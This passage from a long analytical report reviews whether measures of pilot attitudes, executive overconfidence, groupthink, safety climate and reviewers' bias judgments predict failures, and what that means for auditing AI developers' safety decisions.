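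### What the attitude scores correlate with

Researchers disagree most sharply about self-confidence. Molesworth and Chang (2021), in *Predicting Pilots Risk Taking Behaviour*, report that in Hunter's 2005 study, pilots who believed more strongly in their own ability had been in more incidents, with a correlation of 0.21. Gautam and Garg (2021), in *Impact of Perceived Stress, Safety Attitude and Flight Experience*, gave the short scale to 360 Indian Air Force aviators (220 pilots and 140 navigators) and found that the more self-confident aviators had been in fewer hazardous events, with a correlation of −0.50.

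Both results could be right. Confidence partly reflects skill, and overconfidence is the part that exceeds skill. Among transport crews that an air force has selected and trained, the more confident members may simply be more skilled. Gautam and Garg describe a curve in which events fall as self-confidence increases, then rise again at the highest levels, where they suspect overconfidence. A scale that measures only confidence cannot distinguish confidence based on skill from overconfidence.

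The evidence is more consistent for risk orientation. In Gautam and Garg's sample, it correlated positively with hazardous events (0.63), while safety orientation correlated negatively (−0.66). Hyde and Cross summarise a 2013 study by Joseph and Reddy of 275 Indian Army helicopter pilots, which found significant links in the same directions. Pilots who admit to taking chances also report more close calls, which is the best evidence that an attitude questionnaire measures something real.

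Gautam and Garg's results support the direction of the link between attitudes and hazardous events, but they are a poor guide to its strength because the reported numbers are inconsistent. The correlation between the total attitude score and hazardous events is −0.594 in the text but −0.773 in a table. The same table gives −0.594 for attitude and stress, so they may have copied the wrong figure. They also report that stress alone explains about 66% of the variation in events, but its correlation of 0.57 allows only 32% (0.57 squared). And if safety orientation was measured as unreliably in India as it was in Italy, a correlation of −0.66 would have been very hard to obtain.

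Hyde and Cross looked at a behaviour instead, asking 109 pilots whether they always completed their safety checklists. Neither self-confidence nor risk orientation made a significant difference to their answers. But of the 81 pilots who answered, 59 strongly agreed and 22 somewhat agreed that they did. With so little variation, hardly any attitude could have predicted the answers.

### Misjudging a risk and accepting it

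A pilot who feels invulnerable might fail to see a danger, or might see it and fly anyway. Hunter's 2002 study tried to separate these two possibilities. To measure risk perception, he asked pilots to rate the risk of 26 activities from 1 to 100, as if they were going to do them the next day. The list included flying between two thunderstorms 25 miles apart and, for comparison, riding in an elevator. The pilots also rated 17 situations involving another pilot.

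He measured risk tolerance with three computer games. In one, pilots chose from ten aircraft, one of them supposedly defective. Each safe flight earned points, but picking the defective aircraft lost all the points from that round, so pilots had to decide when to stop. In the other two, they chose between a short route through bad weather and a longer, safer one. The best players entered a draw for a satellite navigation receiver, which gave pilots a reason to take some risks but not excessive ones.

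Pilots who thought they faced less risk when flying through bad weather reported more hazardous events (−0.20). Their ratings of other pilots' risks were not significantly linked to events, and neither were their scores on any of the tolerance games.

A correlation of −0.20 is small. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 pilots in the half that saw less risk would be in the half with more events, compared with 50 by chance. Flying time explains part of the correlation, because pilots who fly more have more opportunities for trouble and tend to rate the risks lower. When Hunter allowed for flying time and for how risky each pilot found everyday activities, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in events. He wrote that the scales needed more work before pilots could use them even as a simple exercise in self-awareness.

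Hunter found the pattern encouraging because, he argued, trainers can teach people to recognise danger, whereas willingness to accept danger is closer to a personality trait and much harder to change. That conclusion depends on the games having measured risk tolerance, and there is reason to doubt that they did. Each game was internally consistent, with an alpha between 0.86 and 0.91, but scores on the aircraft game correlated at only about 0.2 with scores on the other two. Players also stood to lose only points, which is very different from risking death. Hunter himself mentioned poor measurement as a possible explanation.

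He also describes research in which US Navy students who took more risks in the aircraft game were more likely to pass flight training. A study of 883 US Air Force trainees found no such link. If the Navy result is real, an organisation that screened out risk-takers might lose some of its best people.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. In *A Systematic Review of Multilevel Influenced Risk-Taking*, Harris, Fein and Machin (2022) searched 4,742 records for studies of deliberate risk-taking in small aircraft and helicopters that included commercial pilots, and found ten. None of the seven quantitative studies used a hazardous-attitude scale, even though the review was about why pilots take risks. Their results on risk perception and tolerance conflict. One survey of 364 pilots found no difference in risk perception between those who had flown into bad weather and those who had not. A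 much smaller study, which Harris and colleagues rated as weak, found that pilots whose decisions depended less on the level of threat had been in more hazardous events.

Some of the clearest findings in the review concern the pilot's situation, which an attitude score would not measure. In an experiment with 24 pilots, those led to think about the time and money they would lose by turning back were more likely to continue into bad weather than those led to think about what they would gain. In interviews, pilots described employers who paid them only for completed flights or reminded them how many others wanted the job.

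| Study | Score | Correlation with hazardous events or incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter, about 400 US pilots | Risk seen in flying through bad weather oneself | −0.20 |
| Same | Risk tolerance, three games | −0.02 to −0.04, not significant |
| Hunter's 2005 study, as reported by Molesworth and Chang | Self-confidence | 0.21 |
| Gautam and Garg, 360 Indian aviators | Self-confidence | −0.50 |
| Same | Risk orientation | 0.63 |
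| Same | Safety orientation | −0.66 |

### Does training cut errors by half?

Attitude training might help pilots even if attitude scores predict very little. Furedy writes that the FAA credits training in aeronautical decision-making with reducing in-flight errors by up to 50%. The figure goes back at least to the 1987 manual by Diehl and colleagues. According to its abstract, pilots who trained with prototype versions of the material made about 10% to 50% fewer mistakes, and the differences were statistically significant.

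The trials measured mistakes rather than accidents. The abstract does not define "mistake" or state how many pilots took part or how long the improvement lasted. A 50% drop would be much stronger evidence for the training if observers had counted dangerous decisions in the air than if pilots had just answered questions about the course they had taken. The people reporting the success had also helped develop the training.

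Even a reliable 50% reduction in mistakes would not show that the list of attitudes works. The manual that came out of the trials also teaches pilots to assess the aircraft, the weather and the purpose of the flight, to manage stress, and to check their own fitness before take-off. Any of these could reduce mistakes. A trial would have to compare the full course with the same course minus the attitudes and antidotes to find out what they contribute.

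Furedy's study examined whether attitudes differ between stages of training. He gave the long scale to 185 students at two American universities, 139 with basic training and 46 at a more advanced level. Scores run from 1 to 5:

| Scale | Basic training | Advanced training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | 2.33 | 2.08 | 0.004 |
| Self-confidence | 3.82 | 3.64 | 0.024 |
| Anti-authority | 2.14 | 2.08 | 0.43 |
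| Impulsivity | 2.50 | 2.47 | 0.71 |
| Macho | 2.69 | 2.75 | 0.52 |
| Worry | 2.97 | 2.99 | 0.86 |
| Average of all six | 2.74 | 2.67 | 0.06 |

Only resignation and self-confidence were significantly lower among the advanced students. With seven comparisons, one can easily appear significant by chance, and after a standard correction only the difference in resignation remains significant. That difference is moderate, about half a standard deviation. Lower self-confidence may not be an improvement if Gautam and Garg are right that confident aviators have fewer hazardous events.

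Furedy compared different students at a single time, so he couldn't see whether anyone had changed. Students who felt helpless may have given up before reaching the advanced level, which would lower the average for resignation even if training did nothing. He also had no comparison group without attitude training. His results cast doubt on the supposed mechanism, in which training makes pilots safer by weakening their hazardous attitudes. They don't refute the claim about errors, because he measured attitudes and the trials measured mistakes. If errors really fell by half, some other part of the course may be the reason.

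### From a pilot's answers to a company's decisions

In the studies that link attitude scores to hazardous events, the same pilots supplied both. Pilots who are more willing to admit taking chances may also be more willing to admit running low on fuel, and that alone would produce a correlation. Hunter promised anonymity, and Diehl and colleagues told readers they could keep their scores private. Employees of an AI company would have less reason to be frank if their answers could delay a release, especially when the safe answer to a statement like the one about ducking below minimums is obvious.

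It is also unclear whether the attitudes came before the events. Hunter's pilots reported events from the past two years but gave their current attitudes. A pilot who ran out of fuel may have become more cautious since, which would hide a link between recklessness and trouble. Another who ran out of fuel without being harmed may feel safer as a result, in which case the event produced the attitude. To find out, researchers would have to score pilots' attitudes first and then track their accidents. If 5% of high scorers and 3% of low scorers had an accident over the next two years, the study would need about 3,000 pilots to detect the difference reliably. That's feasible in aviation, but there are far fewer than 3,000 frontier AI developers.

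A company would also have to decide whose attitudes to score. A pilot who flies alone makes the decision and usually shares the consequences. Testers, managers and executives all play a part in a release decision, and most of the people it could harm don't work at the company. Averaging scores across the staff could hide one reckless executive, while scoring only the executive would leave out colleagues who might overrule them.

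A developer would also need its own count of close calls, perhaps including skipped tests and faults that users found before the company did. If the count also included every release that staff postponed because of a doubt, it would repeat the flaw in Hunter's list, and the most careful teams could have the worst records.

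## Do overconfidence, groupthink and safety culture predict failures in organisations?

Researchers have scored chief executives for overconfidence, decision-making groups for groupthink and workforces for safety culture, and compared the scores with takeovers, foreign-policy failures and injuries respectively. None of the studies below covered AI developers.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

People who call someone overconfident may mean different things. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three:

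- *Overestimation* is believing that one's own performance is better than it is. A safety team thinks its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests when it blocks 90%.
- *Overplacement* is wrongly ranking oneself above others. The team thinks its filter is the best in the industry, and it is the third best.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. The team is almost certain that the filter blocks between 94% and 96%, though its tests are consistent with anything from 85% to 99%.

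Moore and Healy report that on hard tasks people overestimate their own results but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they do the reverse. One explanation is that people know little about their own results and even less about anyone else's, so their guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects to answer 5 out of 10 quiz questions correctly, but the quiz is very hard and everyone gets 2. A participant who has some idea how badly it went might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others. Making an advanced AI system safe is also hard, so a developer could badly overestimate its safeguards while believing that its rivals have better ones. Asking staff how they compare with competitors would not reveal that overestimate.

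Overprecision is the easiest of the three to score. For each of many questions, a person gives a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, and the researcher counts how many ranges contain it. As few as half do, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

Overconfidence on one task predicts overconfidence on another only if it is a stable trait. In a conference poster, Li (2024) compared baseball forecasts, reasoning puzzles and guesses about weight, and found that overestimation and overplacement were not stable across them. Overprecision might be, depending on how the researcher asks. Most research on chief executives infers overconfidence from how they handle money, so its measures may not predict their safety decisions.

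### What chief executives do with their stock options

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant, for up to ten years. If that price was $100 and the shares now trade at $150, using the option brings a profit of $50 a share. An ordinary investor would often do well to wait, but an executive's pay, shares and reputation already depend on the company, and the executive can't sell the options or legally bet against the shares. A cautious executive should therefore take a large profit early and invest it elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) reasoned that executives who keep waiting believe the share price will keep rising under their leadership.

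Their most widely used measure, Longholder, covers executives who at least once held an option into its final year. In later work they also required the share price to be at least 40% above the option's exercise price at the start of that year. Holder 67 covers executives who repeatedly kept options past the fifth year even though the shares had risen by at least 67%. Net Buyer covers executives who were net buyers of company shares in more years than they were net sellers during their first five years in the data.

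Malmendier and Tate applied these measures to 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. They expected overconfident executives to think that investors undervalue the company. Such executives would refuse to issue shares to fund projects, and would invest whenever the company had cash. As predicted, for each extra dollar of cash flow, executives in the Holder 67 group increased investment by about 23 cents more than the others did. Among the fifth of companies with the tightest finances, the gap between Longholders and other executives was about 50 cents. These results show distorted financial judgment, but not whether it led to anything a safety auditor would call a failure.

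Takeovers come closer to being failures, because they often lose money for the buyer's shareholders. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, found that Longholders made at least one takeover in 108 of 662 company-years (16%), and other executives in 343 of 3,249 (11%). The odds of a takeover, which are the years with one divided by the years without, were 0.195 for Longholders and 0.118 for other executives, a difference of 65%. However, the correlation is only about 0.07, and other executives accounted for three-quarters of the years with a takeover.

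Investors also liked the Longholders' deals less. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the change expected from market movements, compared with 0.12% for other executives' deals. The gap grew to more than one percentage point once Malmendier and Tate allowed for how the company paid and other features of the deal. The share price is useful because investors set it before anyone knows how the merger works out, but it measures only their expectations.

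### Optimism, inside knowledge or a taste for risk?

An executive might hold on to options because of good news that investors haven't heard. Waiting should then be profitable, but on average it wasn't. Malmendier and Tate calculated that the typical Longholder would have done no worse by exercising the option a year earlier and investing the money in an index of large American companies. When they separated Longholders who gained by waiting from those who lost, only those who lost were significantly more inclined to make takeovers. But the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.14), so this is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it seems.

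Risk tolerance is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A risk-tolerant executive would hold options longer and might enjoy buying companies. Malmendier and Tate reply that such a person would have no reason to avoid paying with shares or to prefer targets in unrelated industries, and Longholders did both. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) mention other reasons for holding options that don't involve overconfidence, such as postponing tax or a board that forbids the executive to cash in.

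Malmendier and Tate point out that general optimism about the economy gives nobody a reason to keep their wealth in one company. They also note that an overprecise executive should value an option less. Large price swings make an option more valuable, because its owner collects the gains and can let it lapse after a fall, but an overprecise executive expects small swings. This matters for safety because the measure can pick up overestimation but will tend to miss an executive who is far too sure of a test result.

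Kaplan and colleagues compared the measure with ratings of personality and ability from a consulting firm, which had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior jobs for about four hours each. Of these candidates, 67 later ran publicly traded companies, and nine of the 67 were Longholders. The interviewers had rated these nine lower on characteristics including listening, openness to criticism and general ability. A board would want to know this about someone who decides whether to release a dangerous system. However, nine people is a very small sample, some differences across the 28 characteristics could have arisen by chance, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence itself.

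If several measures capture the same trait, they should pick out roughly the same people. The 2004 study gives these counts:

| Measure | Executives it could classify | Classified as overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Longholder | 661 | 85 (13%) |
| Holder 67 | 113 | 58 (51%) |
| Net Buyer | 158 | 97 (61%) |

The groups differ, so the percentages needn't match exactly, but a trait is not well defined if one executive in eight has it on one test and most have it on another. The correlation between Longholder and Holder 67 was 0.25, and between Holder 67 and Net Buyer it was only 0.06. Malmendier and Tate defend low correlations as normal for rough measures of something nobody can see directly. Hill, Kern and White (2014), in *Are we overconfident in executive overconfidence research?*, analysed seven indirect measures and concluded that they do not agree adequately with each other. Hill and colleagues'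 position is more convincing, at least for anyone who wants to label a particular executive.

One measure of overconfidence uses press coverage and needs no financial data. In their takeover study, Malmendier and Tate compared the number of newspaper articles that called an executive "confident" or "optimistic" with the number that used words like "cautious" or "frugal". Executives with more "confident" articles than "cautious" ones had 1.8 times the odds of making their first takeover. An outsider could quickly do the same count for the head of an AI company, but hindsight can distort it. About a fifth of the "confident" articles described the trait as high or excessive, and many of those appeared after a big decision had gone badly. Malmendier and Tate excluded them, but someone who searches the coverage after a scandal will find plenty. Collins remarks in *Overconfidence* that people who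 blame a failure on overconfidence have rarely assessed it beforehand.

### Injuries, product safety and profits

Studies of workplace safety are more relevant to AI, but their findings conflict. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found higher injury rates under overconfident chief executives, and traced them to heavier workloads and a poor safety culture. The link was weaker where unions or corporate governance were stronger. *Safety First!* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, 2021) found fewer industrial accidents under overconfident chief executives, because they spend more on research and new equipment, and newer machines tend to be safer.

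Even the size of the benefit is unclear. Banerjee and colleagues put the reduction at about 2.4%, and the companies in their data averaged 22 accidents per 100 company-years. Taken literally, that means about half an accident fewer per 100 company-years. But if the figure comes straight from their regression, which used the logarithm of one plus the number of accidents, it means about three fewer, or 13%.

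Both findings could be true, since overworked staff might suffer more minor injuries while better machines prevent explosions. The mechanism in Chen and colleagues' study looks more relevant to an AI developer, because overspending at a factory may buy safer machines, but at an AI company it mostly buys more computing power and stronger models.

Pay makes it harder to tell whether an executive is overconfident. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research at the University of Notre Dame that linked paying chief executives in stock options to more product safety problems. Boards grant options partly to make executives bolder, so an auditor who finds a bold executive with many unexercised options has to work out whether the boldness came from the executive's beliefs or the board's incentives. Malmendier and Tate allowed for the size of option holdings, and studies of safety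 would have to do the same.

Overconfidence may be good for business. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combined 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because they took more strategic risks. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2025) also found a positive link. These results count against the idea that a high overconfidence score marks a failing company. They are less reassuring about safety, because measures of company performance leave out most of the harm that products do to other people. An AI developer that profited from risking everyone's safety for ten years without a disaster would count as a success in this research.

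### Groupthink in the archives and the laboratory

Irving Janis diagnosed groupthink in decisions he already knew had ended in fiasco. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues tried to diagnose it more systematically in *Assessing Political Group Dynamics*. Their raters read historians' accounts of decisions Janis had discussed and sorted statements by how well each described the group. The results largely matched Janis's judgments about which groups had suffered from groupthink, but did not support his account of the causes. Janis thought groupthink arises mainly in close-knit groups, especially under threat, but neither closeness nor threat predicted the symptoms. Faults in the group's structure and procedures did, such as a leader who promotes a favoured plan or the lack of any method for weighing alternatives.

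A 1987 paper by Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth, *Decision Making During International Crises*, comes closest to testing whether a score for the decision process predicts the outcome. For 19 crises, they counted faults such as ignoring alternatives or failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice, and outside experts rated how well each crisis turned out for the United States. The correlation between faults and bad outcomes was a little over 0.6, much larger than anything found for stock options.

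There are good reasons to distrust the correlation. With only 19 cases, its true value could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.2 and 0.85. The faults came from histories written after the outcomes were known, and historians look much harder for ignored warnings after a disaster than after a success. The list of faults also covers bad decision-making of any origin, so a president who ignored alternatives alone would get the same score as one whose advisers had talked each other into it.

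Experimenters avoid the hindsight problem by setting up the conditions themselves. In a 1977 experiment by Flowers, some leaders pushed their own solution early and others invited discussion. Groups with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but closeness among members made no clear difference. Won-Woo Park reviewed the research in 1990 and found that most studies had tested only a small part of Janis's theory. Like Flowers, James Esser found little support for closeness as a cause of groupthink in his 1998 review, and more for the leader's influence. Defenders of Janis could fairly answer that an hour in a laboratory doesn't create the loyalty of a cabinet, or of a start-up whose founders have worked together for years.

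Robert Baron drew a more radical conclusion in *So Right It's Wrong* (2005). He argued that Janis had correctly identified the symptoms of groupthink, but that groups also keep quiet about doubts, pressure dissenters and drift toward extreme positions when they face no crisis and their members aren't especially close. That makes groupthink nearly useless as a diagnosis. Suppose that 10 decisions in 100 are poor, and that an auditor finds the symptoms in 90% of the poor decisions and 80% of the sound ones (invented figures). The auditor will flag 81 decisions, of which 9, or 11%, are poor. Picking decisions at random would give 10%.

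The best-supported part of groupthink theory is the effect of a leader who announces a preference early. An auditor can check for this without using psychology, for example by finding out whether the chief executive named a launch date before the safety team reported.

### Safety culture as employees see it

Safety culture means an organisation's shared habits and beliefs about safety. Researchers mostly measure something narrower, safety climate, which is how much priority employees think safety really gets where they work. They ask workers to rate statements about, for example, whether managers deal with hazards promptly or ignore them when a job is running late. They then average the answers across a team or site and compare the averages with injury counts.

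*Workplace Safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, pooled 90 studies. Workers' views of the safety climate, averaged over a work group, had a correlation of about −0.4 with accidents and injuries, the strongest of any factor examined. At that strength, about 63 of every 100 groups in the half with the poorer climate would also be in the half with more injuries, compared with 50 by chance. Individual workers' views had a correlation weaker than −0.2. Averaging probably helps because it cancels out individual moods and grudges.

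In *Safety at Work* (2011), Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues pooled a larger set of 203 samples, covering more than 186,000 workers. They found that across industries, a supportive environment, which includes a good safety climate, was associated with better safety, and hazards were associated with worse safety. Some of the correlation between climate and injuries could therefore reflect the danger of the work. For example, roofers get hurt more often than accountants and may also think less of their employer's safety efforts.

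Many researchers ask employees about the current safety climate and compare the answers with injuries from the past year. This makes it hard to tell which influenced the other, because a team will probably rate management poorly after a colleague is injured. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010), by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, examined the two directions separately. For the climate of whole organisations, both correlations were between −0.2 and −0.3, but past injuries predicted survey answers better than survey answers predicted later injuries. Questionnaires that also covered matters other than climate gave inflated results. The most dependable predictor of injuries was whether employees thought management was committed to safety.

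So part of the −0.4 reflects accidents that had already happened. The rest is modest, but it does predict later accidents, and it is based on far more data than any finding on groupthink.

The survey results also suggest why scores for chief executives, which leave out everyone between them and the front line, predict injuries so poorly. EHS Journal's *New Research* describes a study in which chief executives directly influenced mainly the senior managers closest to them, and affected front-line injuries only through those managers.

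A company can have a good injury record and still be at serious risk of a disaster. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, a panel that examined the company's American refineries concluded that BP had taken its improving injury rate as a sign that it had the larger hazards under control. The meta-analyses mostly cover ordinary injuries, such as slips and cuts, which happen often enough to count, whereas catastrophic failures of an AI system would resemble the explosion.

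A scaffolder who answers a safety climate survey knows whether the scaffold wobbles and could be hurt if it does. Most employees of an AI company never see the tests of what its models know about biological weapons, and any harm would fall largely on strangers. They could therefore sincerely report an excellent safety climate at a company that takes terrible risks. Their answers about management would probably be more informative, because they see how managers treat a colleague who asks for a delay.

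### Scoring an AI developer from outside

| | Overconfidence of the chief executive | Groupthink | Safety climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strength of the link** | About 0.07 with takeovers; contradictory for injuries | A little over 0.6 between decision faults and bad outcomes, in 19 crises | About −0.4 with injuries for group scores; −0.2 to −0.3 for organisations |
| **Independence from the outcome** | Good for stock options, doubtful for press coverage | Poor in historical cases, good in experiments | Mixed, because injuries change the answers |
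| **What the scorer needs** | Records of option holdings, or newspapers | Minutes, or candid accounts by people who were present | Access to employees |

The strongest correlation in the table comes from the study in which knowledge of the outcome was most likely to influence the scores, and the weakest comes from the measure that such knowledge could least easily affect. Three lines of research are too few to prove a pattern, and they predict different things. But if a developer commissions a review of an old decision and it finds an impressive correlation between biases and bad results, the developer should first suspect that hindsight influenced the findings.

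An outsider can't do much with any of these measures. Kaplan and colleagues took their option data from US filings by publicly traded companies, so their method doesn't work for a company that files nothing. It is also slow, since a ten-year option granted on the day Anthropic was founded in 2021 would not enter its final year until 2030. Newspaper coverage is available immediately, but it reflects an executive's public manner at least as much as any belief. In more than half of the "confident" articles in Malmendier and Tate's study, the executives were describing themselves.

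Assessing groupthink requires records that companies rarely release except in a lawsuit or after a leak, when everyone already knows that something went wrong. Safety climate has the best evidence behind it, and a developer could survey its staff soon. Outsiders would have to rely on employees who are willing to talk, and those with a grievance are more likely to talk than those who think the company is careful. Thor used a machine-learning measure of corporate culture instead of a survey, which may avoid this problem, and found that companies with a stronger culture had fewer safety violations and lower injury rates. But the measure covered culture in general, and nobody appears to have tested it on the kind of harm that an AI developer could cause.

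## Can reviewers agree on which bias is present before they know the outcome?

People usually look for the biases behind a decision after it has turned out badly. If knowing about the bad result makes them see more biases, their findings are weak evidence about the decision. Medicine is a good place to test this, because hospitals regularly review the records of patients who came to harm, and researchers can show physicians the same record with different endings.

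### Thirty-seven physicians and eight cases

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, ran the most direct test. They recruited physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, expecting its members to know the common biases. The 37 participants each read eight cases in which a doctor works towards a diagnosis, and marked on a list any biases they saw. Each case had two about equally likely diagnoses. In half of the cases the ending implied that the doctor had picked the correct one, and in the other half the wrong one. The doctor's reasoning was the same in both versions.

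The physicians marked an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis was correct and 3.45 when it was wrong. They marked individual biases 73% to 125% more often after a wrong diagnosis. Sherbino, who was one of the researchers, and Frank add in *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109* that only 8% of reviewers thought the doctor had made a diagnostic error when the outcome was good, compared with 60% when it was bad. That shift is partly defensible, since some physicians would call any wrong diagnosis an error, however careful the doctor had been. But that doesn't justify marking more biases, because biases are supposed to describe how the doctor reasoned.

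The physicians also found nearly two biases per case when everything ended well. Some of these may have been real, because a doctor can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. Even so, an inquiry can't explain a failure just by finding a bias or two in the record. Finding three or four wouldn't be enough either, because these physicians found as many when the only difference was that the case ended badly.

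### What an agreement of 0.044 means

The physicians did not agree on which biases were present. For individual biases, kappa ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two reviewers read 100 cases and each marks anchoring in 30 of them. The table shows how often their marks would coincide at these levels of kappa and, for comparison, at 0.52. Two general practitioners reached 0.52 in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) when they sorted written comments on trainee doctors by whether the comments concerned the patient's outcome. They had first agreed on rules and practised together.

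| Of 100 cases | Kappa 0 | Kappa 0.044 | Kappa 0.52 | Kappa 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers mark anchoring | 9 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Only one marks it | 42 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Neither marks it | 49 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Anchoring has the highest agreement figure of any bias, at 0.044. If one reviewer has marked anchoring in a case, the chance that the other has marked it too is about 33%, and it would be 30% if the other reviewer had placed the marks without reading the cases.

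These figures are not conclusive. Sherbino and Frank report that the researchers acknowledged limitations, including the small sample, a possible lack of detail in the cases and unclear definitions of biases in the literature. The choice of cases also affects kappa, which depends on reviewers marking a bias in some cases and not in others. If all the cases are about equally ambiguous, reviewers have little basis for agreeing on which ones show the bias. Physicians might agree much more on a flagrant example of anchoring, but that wouldn't help an auditor much, since the decisions that need an audit are mostly ambiguous.

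Overlapping definitions probably contributed to the disagreement. A list from the Betsy Lehman Center (2023), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, includes premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before verifying it), anchoring (fixating on an early piece of information) and search satisficing (stopping the search once something is found). A doctor who hears a cough, thinks of pneumonia and looks no further has arguably done all three, so three reviewers could see the same fault and each mark a different bias. Merging overlapping categories might raise agreement, but it would not stop knowledge of the outcome from influencing reviewers' judgments.

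Reviewers in other fields sometimes report much better agreement. In *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of engineering failures such as the flawed mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope, a second person repeated the search for causes in seven projects and agreed with the original findings 82% of the time. However, that figure isn't corrected for chance. If each person had marked only a tenth of the possible causes as present, they would have agreed that often by chance, giving a kappa of 0, whereas kappa would be 0.64 if each had marked half. Both people also knew that every project had failed.

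### A pass becomes a fail

Van Sassen and colleagues confirmed in 2023 that a case's ending affects how reviewers judge it, though they asked reviewers to give marks and comments, not to name biases. They gave 62 Dutch supervisors six cases in which a trainee doctor fails to consider a second diagnosis. In one, the trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without testing for a blood clot in the lung. The case ends with the patient either recovering or turning out to have the clot.

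On a scale from 1 to 10, the supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did not. The lowest passing mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the patient's outcome alone moved the average from a pass to a fail. The supervisors scored each trainee again after writing their comments, and the scores barely changed, so giving reasons did not remove the effect.

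About 97% of the points in the comments concerned how the trainee had reached the diagnosis, not what happened to the patient. Someone who read only the comments would have thought the supervisors were judging the process. An incident report that discusses only the release team's reasoning could mislead a developer in the same way.

### Biases or missing knowledge?

Many physicians blame biases for most diagnostic errors. In 2005 Mark Graber and colleagues published a review of 100 such errors at academic hospitals. About two-thirds involved a cognitive bias, usually premature closure, and only around 3% of the faults they identified were gaps in knowledge.

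Critics of this view, including Geoffrey Norman, who worked on the study of the 37 physicians, object that a review of errors can't show how often the same habits lead to correct diagnoses. A doctor who recognises pneumonia within a minute and stops looking has closed the case early, but if the patient does have pneumonia, colleagues will attribute the quick diagnosis to experience. *Why do we love to hate ourselves?* (2017), a reader's letter to the journal that published the study, uses the name "hypothesis of special cause" for the assumption that bad results must come from a different kind of thinking than good ones.

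Norman also argues that blaming an error on premature closure can reverse cause and effect. A doctor may skip the decisive test because they are thinking of the wrong disease, and they may be doing so because they never learned that the right one can cause the same symptoms. A Dutch team that reviewed the records of patients with shortness of breath, including many whose care had gone well, found insufficient knowledge behind faulty steps. The team's paper, *Design of a study on suboptimal cognitive acts in the diagnostic process*, argues that outcomes could not have influenced the reviewers in most cases, because most of the faults had done no harm. This is too optimistic, since a good outcome can make reviewers lenient.

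In several experiments, telling doctors to be thorough instead of fast made no difference to their accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that quick intuition causes most errors. In another, correct diagnoses took less time than wrong ones, although that may only mean that hard cases take longer. A severe time limit did increase errors among novices.

Teaching doctors to guard against bias avoids some of these problems, because it doesn't require reviewers to agree about past cases. Experiments have shown that doctors who have just seen one disease are more likely to mistake a similar-looking case for it, which is availability bias. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician who has long promoted such teaching, argues that doctors can learn to recognise the situations in which a bias is likely and then reason more deliberately. But trials of this training have mostly been disappointing.

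The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. In another Dutch experiment, 62 hospital residents first assessed cases of certain diseases and then diagnosed new cases, four of which resembled the earlier diseases but were different ones. Residents who knew the distinguishing features well misdiagnosed an average of 0.35 of these four cases as the earlier disease, compared with 0.97 for those who knew them less well. The two groups did not differ significantly on cases that didn't resemble the ones they had just seen. The bias seems to have affected mainly residents who lacked the knowledge to resist it. An investigator could correctly attribute the same error to availability or to ignorance, but the hospital could use only the second explanation to decide what to teach.

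Reviewers at an AI developer would face the same choice. Suppose a team checks that its model refuses dangerous requests in English, and after release users get the answers by asking in another language. A reviewer could call this premature closure. But if nobody on the team knew that refusals can be weaker in other languages, a warning against premature closure would probably have helped less than a colleague who did know.

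### Seeing bias in oneself

The reviewers in the medical experiments judged strangers, but when a company audits itself, the reviewers judge their colleagues or themselves. People tend to see biases in others more readily than in themselves. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) gave this tendency its name. Pronin and colleagues described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, calling each one a "tendency" or an "effect", and asked them to rate from 1 to 9 how strongly they and the average American showed it. The mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Since Stanford students might really be less biased than the average American, Pronin and colleagues asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, with mean ratings of 5.05 for themselves and 5.85 for their classmates.

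In a further study, 91 students compared themselves with other students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that most people overrate themselves in this way. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had overrated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Some of the 60 were no doubt right, because some people are better than average, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

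Students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because people eventually find out about these failings, for instance when they miss a deadline. A self-audit should therefore work better for biases that produce visible evidence. A safety team that writes down how many faults it expects users to find, and later counts the faults they found, will learn something about its optimism that it could not learn through introspection.

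### Does intelligence or training help?

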